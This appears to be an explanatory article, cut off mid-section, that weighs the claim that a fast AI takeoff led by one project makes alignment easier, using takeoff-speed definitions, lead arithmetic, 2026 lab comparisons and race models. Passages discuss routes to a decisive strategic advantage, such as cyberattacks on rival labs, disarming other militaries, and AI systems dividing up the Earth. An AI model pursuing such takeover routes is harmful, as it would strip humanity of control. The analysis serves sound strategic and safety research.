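# The claim that a fast takeoff led by a single project makes AI alignment easier

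## What the claim says and who has made it

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last, or whether one developer or many would go through it. Most people who worry about advanced AI hope for a slow takeoff. Given years or decades, researchers could study weaker systems before building stronger ones, and governments could react to what they saw.

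According to a minority view, a fast takeoff led by a single project (one developer, company or state programme) could make AI alignment easier. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A fast takeoff might put the project so far ahead that no rival could pressure it to cut corners. The project might then also be strong enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system.

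### How fast is fast, and how far ahead is ahead

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures a takeoff from the point when a machine roughly matches an ordinary human adult in general intellectual ability to the point when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would leave people time to try one approach after another, train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate one would leave time to use existing institutions, but hardly to build new ones. In a fast one, people would have only the preparations they had already made. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one, but *Superintelligence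 6*, a reading-group summary, notes that he did not rule it out.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the best-known case for expecting a slow takeoff, counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it ever doubles within one. World output now takes about 25 years to double, growing about 3% a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one means 100%. So Christiano is asking whether weaker AI systems will have transformed the world by the time very powerful ones arrive. A takeoff can count as slow by this definition and still be over in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

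Other authors put the boundary between fast and slow elsewhere, so two people can agree on what will happen and still disagree about whether to call it slow. The online textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a slow takeoff as one of months or years. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, call days to months fast and years or decades slow. Their division suits this argument best.

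Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder prevail over everyone else combined and achieve "complete world domination". His term "singleton" refers to a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to prevent any challenge to itself. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be a democracy or a set of global norms with effective enforcement, as well as a dictatorship or a machine. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to set up a singleton, but could in principle decline to. The outcome is unipolar if one AI or project dominates at the end, and multipolar if several have comparable power.

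### The argument in five premises

The case for speed usually appears in fragments. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The faster the takeoff, the likelier it is that one project ends it far ahead of all the others.
2. A project without close rivals has less reason to skimp on safety.
3. With fewer powerful systems, and fewer decisions about releasing them, there are fewer ways to fail.
4. A leader whose AI is aligned can prevent later failures by stopping others from building misaligned systems.
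5. These gains outweigh the costs, which are the lost time for finding and correcting mistakes and the concentration of power in few hands.

The opening premise depends on how much the projects' takeoffs overlap. If two projects are six months apart, the leader finishes a three-week takeoff long before the follower starts, whereas a ten-year takeoff would overlap with the follower's for nearly all of its length.

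The premise about rivals depends on what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If the tax is a three-month delay, a project with a competitor one month behind would lose first place by accepting the delay, while a project with a two-year lead would still finish first. The premise is only that a project without close rivals is under less pressure to skip alignment work. Such a project can still be careless, or badly mistaken about how safe its system is.

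The argument depends heavily on the word "aligned" in the fourth premise. If the leading system is misaligned, the advantage that was supposed to let the project stop other people's mistakes also lets it stop them from correcting its own. The leader therefore has to get alignment right the first time, with little chance to practise, and that is the ability most in doubt when a takeoff is fast.

### Three things "easier" can mean

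The claim that a scenario makes alignment easier can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who make the claim may mean that the technical problem gets easier, so that researchers need fewer new ideas or less testing to build a system that does what they want. Most discussion of the technical problem favours a slow takeoff. A forum post by a user named KR, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, concludes that a slow takeoff probably comes with "a less thorny technical alignment problem", since engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch something dangerous before it becomes a catastrophe. However, one reader of Christiano's essay replied in 2018 that a slow takeoff is in some ways worse, because an aligned system would then have to compete successfully with misaligned rivals.

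Bostrom gives a more striking example of a technical gain, though it does not come from a fast takeoff. He imagines that the first machine intelligences are emulations, software copies of human brains, made by a project with a six-month lead. If the emulations run 100,000 times faster than a biological brain, they can put fifty thousand years of thought into the control problem (his name for much of what is now called alignment) before emulations from any other project compete with them. If the project uses its six months to form a singleton, they can have as long as they like. Dominance would make the research easier in this case, but the extra time comes from the project's lead and its patience to use that lead for research before building anything more dangerous. A takeoff from human level to superintelligence in a weekend would leave no such interval, however far behind the competition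 was.

Tractability can also refer to how willing developers are to do the work. If an aligned system cost 10% more than an unaligned one, a small laboratory with no close competitors might be persuaded to pay the difference. A large company selling nearly human-level AI in a crowded market would have customers, shareholders and competitors to consider, and a slow takeoff leaves more time for such companies to develop. This argument is about incentives, and it depends on someone knowing how to spend the extra 10% to make the system aligned.

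In its broadest sense, the claim means that total risk is lower, counting everything that can go wrong both before and after the first powerful system exists. Total risk can fall even if the technical problem gets harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a single project rushing through a fast takeoff has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if it succeeds, nobody else gets to try. In a slow takeoff, more time for testing reduces the risk to 10% per attempt, but five projects each make one. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, roughly twice the risk of the fast takeoff.

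That sum depends mostly on the assumption that the projects are independent. Projects that use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, and with perfect correlation the slow takeoff's total drops back to 10%. The risk also depends on whether one failure among five would be fatal or the other four projects could contain it.

Of the five premises, the one about rivals concerns willingness, and those about fewer systems and prevention concern total risk. None of these three is a claim that the technical problem becomes easier, which is how someone new to the debate would probably understand "makes alignment easier".

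### Speed and the number of projects

Speed and the number of leading projects are separate questions, though the debate has often treated them as one. The abstract of *Takeoff speeds* describes a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group, so the definition already assumes a single project. In Christiano's sketch of the fast scenario, whoever builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) also has a decisive strategic advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a fast takeoff, objected to the sketch's economics in a live commentary on the essay. Christiano had economic growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000%, while Yudkowsky expects it to stay at about 5% until everybody dies.

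The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* helpfully uses separate columns for whether AI development will jump suddenly and whether a single project will dominate. It lists Yudkowsky as expecting both and Christiano as expecting neither. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued from historical analogies that one project could pull decisively ahead without a sudden jump. He called this one argument among many.

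The researcher Andrew Critch has described a scenario called the "flash economy", in which takeoff is fast but no single project leads. After a key breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent within months, which is slow enough for the new capabilities to spread between them. The systems divide up the Earth and the space above it to avoid fighting one another, and run an enormously productive economy that eventually uses up what people need to live.

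| | One project far ahead | Several projects of comparable power |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Yudkowsky: one system races past everyone else | Critch: several systems become superintelligent within months |
| **Slow takeoff** | Kokotajlo: a lead becomes decisive without a sudden jump | Christiano: growth accelerates across the economy, with no single winner |

People who argue for speed generally compare a fast takeoff led by one project (top left of the table) with a slow takeoff involving several (bottom right). These cases differ in both speed and the number of projects. If the first is safer, that might be entirely because it has only one project, in which case a slow takeoff with one project would offer the same protection and more time to use it. Speed alone also doesn't provide the benefits of a single leader. In Critch's scenario, takeoff takes only months, but no single project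 leads it.

### Who has made the claim

KR writes in a post that people generally consider a slow takeoff safer, then gives several reasons to doubt this. If AI spreads gradually and nothing terrible happens, people may come to dismiss warnings as alarmism, and a society that depends on AI will be reluctant to scale it back. A sudden danger with a clear threshold may be easier to stop. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists later made similar checks on the particle collider at CERN. KR guesses that a project with the kind of risk a fast takeoff poses would also be halted if the arguments against it were clear enough. However, both checks were reassuring, so neither case shows that anyone would have stopped. KR also describes a fast takeoff by one small project as a gamble on that team's ability to prevent disaster, and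 still favors a slow takeoff.

The blogger Scott Alexander comes closer to stating the claim in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), his account of a long dispute between the two men. He writes that a fast takeoff would give little warning, and that researchers would need to have their alignment theory ready in advance, prepared blind and without trial and error. "On the plus side", whoever has the first AI would have complete control over the process, and a sensible team could do everything right without having to lobby governments. A slow takeoff would offer many more chances to influence events, but no one place from which to control them. Alexander covers the advantage of a single decision-maker in about three sentences and doesn't say which takeoff he would prefer. He concludes that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more that person should work on steering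 governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right beforehand.

Bostrom gives the most careful accounting, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. It comes up while he is asking whether progress in computer hardware is good news. Rapid progress could leave a great deal of spare computing power lying around when someone finally writes the right program, and the takeoff would then be faster. He counts three costs:

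- People have less opportunity to respond and make adjustments while the transition is under way.
- It becomes harder to contain a self-improving AI by keeping hardware away from it, because it needs fewer processors.
- Small projects can compete with large ones, which may be bad if large projects are likelier to solve the control problem and to have acceptable aims.

Against these he sets one benefit, that a singleton becomes more likely. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's summary of the chapter, lists the same points on each side. In the book, he writes that if a singleton is important enough for solving the coordination problems that follow the transition, "it might be worth accepting a greater risk during the intelligence explosion". The problems he has in mind include wars, technology races and economic competition fierce enough to drive a growing population down to subsistence.

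So the benefit Bostrom describes comes after the takeoff, and he expects it to bring more danger during the takeoff, when a project has to get alignment right. A few pages later he says that a slower takeoff could help with the control problem but would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, and he finds the desirability of that outcome "very doubtful". He tentatively defends the claim about total risk but gives up the technical one. He also judges faster hardware progress undesirable on balance, setting aside the special interests of people now alive, unless coordination failures after the transition, or other threats to humanity's survival, turn out to be extremely large.

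Expecting a fast takeoff with one winner also doesn't mean welcoming it. Yudkowsky accepts something close to the opening premise and thinks the likely result is that everyone dies. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on the outlook of people who expect a single superintelligence, describes the strategy that seems to follow from it: work on alignment, try to build superintelligence first, and give up only as much safety as winning requires. That amount is hard to judge because nobody can see clearly how close the other projects are. People who hold this outlook want a careful project to win, but they don't expect the race to make it more careful.

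Nobody seems to have published an argument that defends all five premises and concludes that a fast takeoff led by one project is safer. Bostrom comes closest, and he says the benefit depends on how bad the coordination failures would otherwise be.

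## Whether a fast takeoff would leave one project in front

The case for speed assumes that a faster takeoff leaves one project further ahead, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a project's capability doubles every d months, and a rival follows exactly the same path L months later. The leader's capability has doubled L/d times since it was at the rival's current level, so the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the rival. For a given L, this ratio is larger when d is smaller.

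How far ahead a three-month lead puts a project depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^0.25, or about 1.2, times as capable as the follower, and customers might barely notice the difference. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is 4,096 times as capable, counting four weeks to a month.

| Capability doubles every | One-week lead | One-month lead | Three-month lead |
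|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.01 times | 1.06 times | 1.19 times |
| 3 months | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 1.19 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 week | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

These figures hold only if the doubling time stays constant, no ideas leak from the leader, and the follower never catches up by copying or spending more. They also require a unit of capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task a model can complete, and puts freely downloadable models 4.4 months behind the best private ones. Since the private models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. That is roughly the difference between a 12-hour job and a 7-hour one. For the same lag to produce an eightfold gap, the doubling time would have to fall to about six weeks.

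Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. A system that can work alone for eight times as long as another is not obviously eight times as good at taking over the world.

### Whether a leader can keep its ideas to itself

The oldest objection is to the assumption that nothing leaks. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools all help to improve one another. UberTool would keep its main improvements secret until it was productive enough to suddenly take over most industries.

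The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and he set out to build tools for building better tools. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks this happened because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

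Hanson also listed features of a contest that affect how far apart competitors end up. Leaks and shared standards keep them close, because everyone can copy the best design. If quality depends on a few crucial choices, the winner can end up far ahead. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team didn't.

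Hanson returned to the objection in 2014, asking why one small project would innovate so much faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can. A project that hides its discoveries also gives up the income from selling them. He compared imagining a single project inventing superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it.

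Later evidence partly supports both men. Hanson expected a capable AI to need thousands of separately built parts. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that today's varied techniques mostly harness one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, a project that found a much better version of that process could pull far ahead. But a simple process is also easy to copy, and many companies now use this one.

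Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that a lead could become decisive even in a slow takeoff was partly an answer to this kind of objection. He pointed out that a leader doesn't have to out-innovate the rest of the world, because it can use everyone else's published ideas and add its own secret ones. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. In naval history, one ship of a new type could sometimes have beaten every ship of the old type combined. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, which would shrink those 30 years to between three years and about four months.

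No country managed a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution. England passed laws to keep its inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could do better, since it would have far fewer people to watch and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. He put the chance of one project gaining a decisive lead at 30% or more.

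Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake his commenters had missed. If every project hoards its ideas, the projects resemble two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars at once. The distance still grows a little, but the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

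The doubling formula shows how much the lead depends on whether a discovery stays private. If capability doubles every year, a project with a three-month lead is 1.19 times as capable as its follower. If the leader then makes a private discovery that lets it double every month, it will be 8 times as capable by the time the follower makes the same discovery three months later. If somebody publishes the discovery instead, both projects start doubling every month on the same day. The leader is still 1.19 times as capable, but the follower can now cover that distance in about a week instead of three months.

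A faster takeoff helps the leader pull away only to the extent that the leader's own work is causing the speed. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that spreading progress across many projects makes a decisive lead much less likely. He still thought such a lead was possible if a single company was doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff of several years began.

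### How many rounds of self-improvement fit into a lead

Even with perfect secrecy, a project would need other advantages to pull far ahead. The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in January 2026 that it would first need a doubling time much shorter than its lead. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) a second, and a new model takes months to train. Early writers on takeoff could imagine doublings in seconds or hours because they pictured a mind that thinks at the speed of a computer chip.

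Millidge estimates that a training run takes three to six months. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. A project with a three-month lead could therefore train about one new generation before its rival reached the project's starting point. With a year's lead, it might train three or four.

For a takeoff to last only days, an AI would need a way to improve without being retrained. Millidge allows that an AI might learn while it works, as people do, or rewrite the ordinary software around the model. Nobody knows how much improvement such methods could produce. The AI would also still need more chips and electricity, which take months or years to arrive no matter how capable it is.

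For one project to stay in front, returns to self-improvement also have to stay high. If a project's rate of progress rises in proportion to its capability, growth is exponential, and a fixed head start keeps the leader ahead by the same ratio. If the rate rises only with the square root of capability, a project that starts near zero grows in capability with the square of elapsed time. A leader with a three-month head start is then 1.8 times as capable as the follower one year after the leader starts, but only 1.1 times as capable after five years, so the follower is catching up in relative terms even though both are still improving.

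Increasing returns would do the opposite. If the rate of improvement rises with the square of capability, then in theory capability becomes infinite at a definite date, and the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's grows without limit as the leader approaches that date. One month before it, a leader with a three-month lead would be 4 times as capable as its rival, and a week before it, 13 times as capable.

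Millidge thinks the circumstantial evidence points to diminishing returns. Under the scaling laws that describe how models improve with size and data, each further reduction in prediction error takes a much larger increase in resources. The field has progressed steadily, but only while spending and staff have grown rapidly. Even with diminishing returns, the leader could still stay far ahead if it levels off well above everyone else. Millidge leans weakly against a runaway and acknowledges how little anyone knows.

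### From a large gap to a decisive one

A leader must also turn its intelligence into power before its rivals catch up. Millidge considers a cyberattack on competing laboratories the quickest route. Winning political influence, or earning enough money to buy up all the computing power, would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. A project stronger than any one rival may also be weaker than several of them together, and rivals who can see it growing have a strong reason to combine. Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be hard to form in AI, because progress depends on rare individuals talking face to face.

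The philosopher William MacAskill's research note *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI succeeded in aligning it. The project would then have to decide whom the system should obey, and the most obvious answer is its own governing board. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project would at some point determine what happens next for the world. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It could also choose to hand power back, for instance by publishing the model.

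MacAskill says that whether a fast takeoff would leave one project in front depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside help. He doesn't treat that outcome as the default. A very fast takeoff could leave nobody dominant if it stalled early, or if it relied on chips that others make. He says current evidence can't rule out an intelligence explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated, which is a much weaker claim than expecting one.

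It also matters whether a company or a state runs the project. A company starts with far less hard power than its own government, which can monitor it and take it over, so it could be far ahead of every other AI developer and still lack a decisive strategic advantage. A state-led project wouldn't face that check, but other countries might threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain until they got access to the model.

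### How far apart developers are in late 2026

No developer has publicly shown a lead of that kind. The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the time since a closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

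Other measures show somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which matters more if cyberattack is the quickest way to make a lead decisive. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, so headline figures may understate the lag.

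Each of these gaps is an upper limit on the leader's visible advantage over its nearest competitor. If the best open-weight model trails by three months, the runner-up trails by three months at most. The limit applies only to publicly released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The lag hasn't widened steadily, either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026. According to Mozilla's figures, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the open models would catch up in about eleven months. The rates may well change, but the formula leaves out the possibility of catching up because it assumes that everyone moves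 at the same pace.

The lead among AI companies has changed hands. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke Epoch AI's index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and the company took the lead. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead.

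The episode supports part of the premise. OpenAI's pace doubled before Anthropic's sped up, and OpenAI led for a while, but it came nowhere close to a decisive advantage. Anthropic found a similar speed-up about a year later and overtook it, roughly as Hanson would have predicted. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies made the same improvement, large-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and that Anthropic made it later.

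### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

For a leader to escape that pattern, its AI would have to improve the next AI faster than competitors could copy the results. The most striking sign that this might be starting comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On OpenAI's own code, the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

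If OpenAI's models did much of the work behind that change, the change is evidence for the premise. gw's explanation is more ordinary: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used spare computing power. A backlog like that produces a burst of progress that ends when the backlog is used up.

Loss also captures only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) points out for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its trend while two broad capability indices have not. To explain this gap, METR hypothesized in a research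 note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

AI progress also accelerated earlier, and automated AI researchers are unlikely to have been the cause. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, when coding agents were still weak. A fourth measure it checked showed no acceleration. That test gives models five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

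Anthropic provides better evidence that AI is helping. The company says its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. From this, Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* (2026) that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what its individual researchers get done. The whole laboratory may not move twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish. Another forum user redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal models in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). The data fit a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Part of that extra speed may come from using Mythos inside the company, but the chart can't establish the cause.

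By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An AI that does well on well-defined test problems may still be far from running a research programme.

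These findings are also going out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Slow progress at Google in October is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory might see a year later.

Strong acceleration would leave one company in front only if that company had much more of it than the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both have AI that helps with research, and each now has a fair idea of how the other is doing. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record knowing that it would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, and Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's. If their models speed up both companies at the same time, the leader gains no extra time to act alone.

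## How the number of developers affects the effort put into safety

The second premise is that a project well ahead of its rivals would have less reason to skimp on safety than one with a rival close behind. Researchers have modelled this competitive pressure mathematically. There is also some evidence from the leading AI companies, several of which have put in writing how a rival's behaviour could change their own safeguards.

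### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

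Taking every safety precaution sets a team back as much as losing one point of capability. If μ is 10, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by neglecting safety. If μ is 0.5, a careless team can beat a much more capable one that takes every precaution.

The teams may also care who wins. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which of them succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

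In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε. This matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

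The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, and zero otherwise.

With e and μ both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero. Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster by taking shortcuts, while the advantage of going slightly faster stays the same.

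### What the teams know about one another

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's caution depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The two options are equally good for the second team when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e (capped at 1) without tempting it to overtake.

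At e = 1, a leader 0.2 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster, while a leader a full point ahead can choose complete safety. At e = 0.5, a lead of half a point is enough for complete safety, because the second team has less to gain by taking risks.

This is the second premise in mathematical form, but it holds only if the lead is large compared with how much safety work slows the leader down. A faster takeoff widens the gap in capability without giving the leader more months for safety work.

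Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that more teams means more danger, which arises when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Extra rivals make a team of any given capability less careful, but they also make it more likely that the winner is very capable, and very capable teams take full precautions.

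When skill matters a lot, the second effect can be larger. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, a team with one rival takes full precautions if its capability is above 1.5, while a team with four rivals does so only above 3. But five teams rarely all fall below 3, so the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 1: two teams | e = 1, μ = 1: five teams | e = 0.5, μ = 5: two teams | e = 0.5, μ = 5: five teams |
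|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

The exception disappears once the teams know one another's capabilities. With the same e and μ, going from two teams to five then more than doubles the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are now closer to knowing each other's capabilities than to ignorance, since each has published its own loss record. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when no team knows anything about any team's capability, including its own, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity. To reduce the number of teams, they mainly suggest encouraging them to merge.

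### What the race model leaves out

In this model, any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to put in the effort, so every disaster happens because some team chose to do less. If instead nobody knew how to make an AI more than 60% safe, even a lone team with unlimited time would face a 40% risk. The model is therefore about teams' willingness to do safety work, and it can't be used to judge whether the technical problem is hard.

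The argument also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Projects that fall behind can still build something dangerous, and they may be more tempted than the leader to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is weak evidence about companies, but if they behave similarly, a large lead could ease the pressure on the leader while making everyone else more reckless. That would matter a great deal if the leader could not stop them.

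### A model in which safety takes time

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, replaces the single choice of a safety level with a takeoff that lasts for months or years. The takeoff begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

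The danger at any moment rises with the AI's capability and with how fast that capability is growing, and it falls as safety researchers learn more. Slower development gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's main scenario, the extra learning reduces the overall risk far more than the extra exposure increases it.

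In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize that represents commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one in three if all three arrive together.

Gan then asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. With three labs racing, the answer is about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard for each month of delay, from three sources:

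- Profits that arrive later are worth less, which accounts for 0.25 points.
- Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which adds 0.5 points.
- Delay reduces the lab's chance of winning the prize, which adds 7.5 points.

If one rule set the same pace for every lab, only the first of these would matter. Somebody would win the prize at any pace, and whoever set the rule would consider the danger to all three labs. The labs as a group would then benefit from a month's delay if it removed at least 0.25 points of hazard, which is one thirty-third of the reduction a racing lab would require before accepting the same delay.

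| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Going from two labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Gan keeps the industry's total hazard the same at a given pace, so the whole increase comes from the labs' decision to go faster. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed amount of hazard, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case tested.

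With only one lab, Gan's formula gives the same result as the common rule, a risk of about 6%. That figure supports the second premise, but the lone lab gets the risk that low by taking 69 months. It is safer than three racing labs because it has no competitors and so slows down. A single project that went through takeoff at full speed would lose most of this benefit.

The 6% is also only the level of risk that is best for the lab. Gan's model counts the future value the lab would lose in a catastrophe, but leaves out everyone else's losses. A project that also weighed those losses would accept less risk.

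A faster takeoff also doesn't make competing labs race less. Gan varied how long the takeoff would last if labs spent half their computing power on capability research, while holding the strength of competition constant. Three racing labs faced a 66% chance of catastrophe when that period was 36 months. When it was 9 months, they raced as hard as they could, finished in 7 months and faced a 77% chance.

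### How much of the danger comes from the contest

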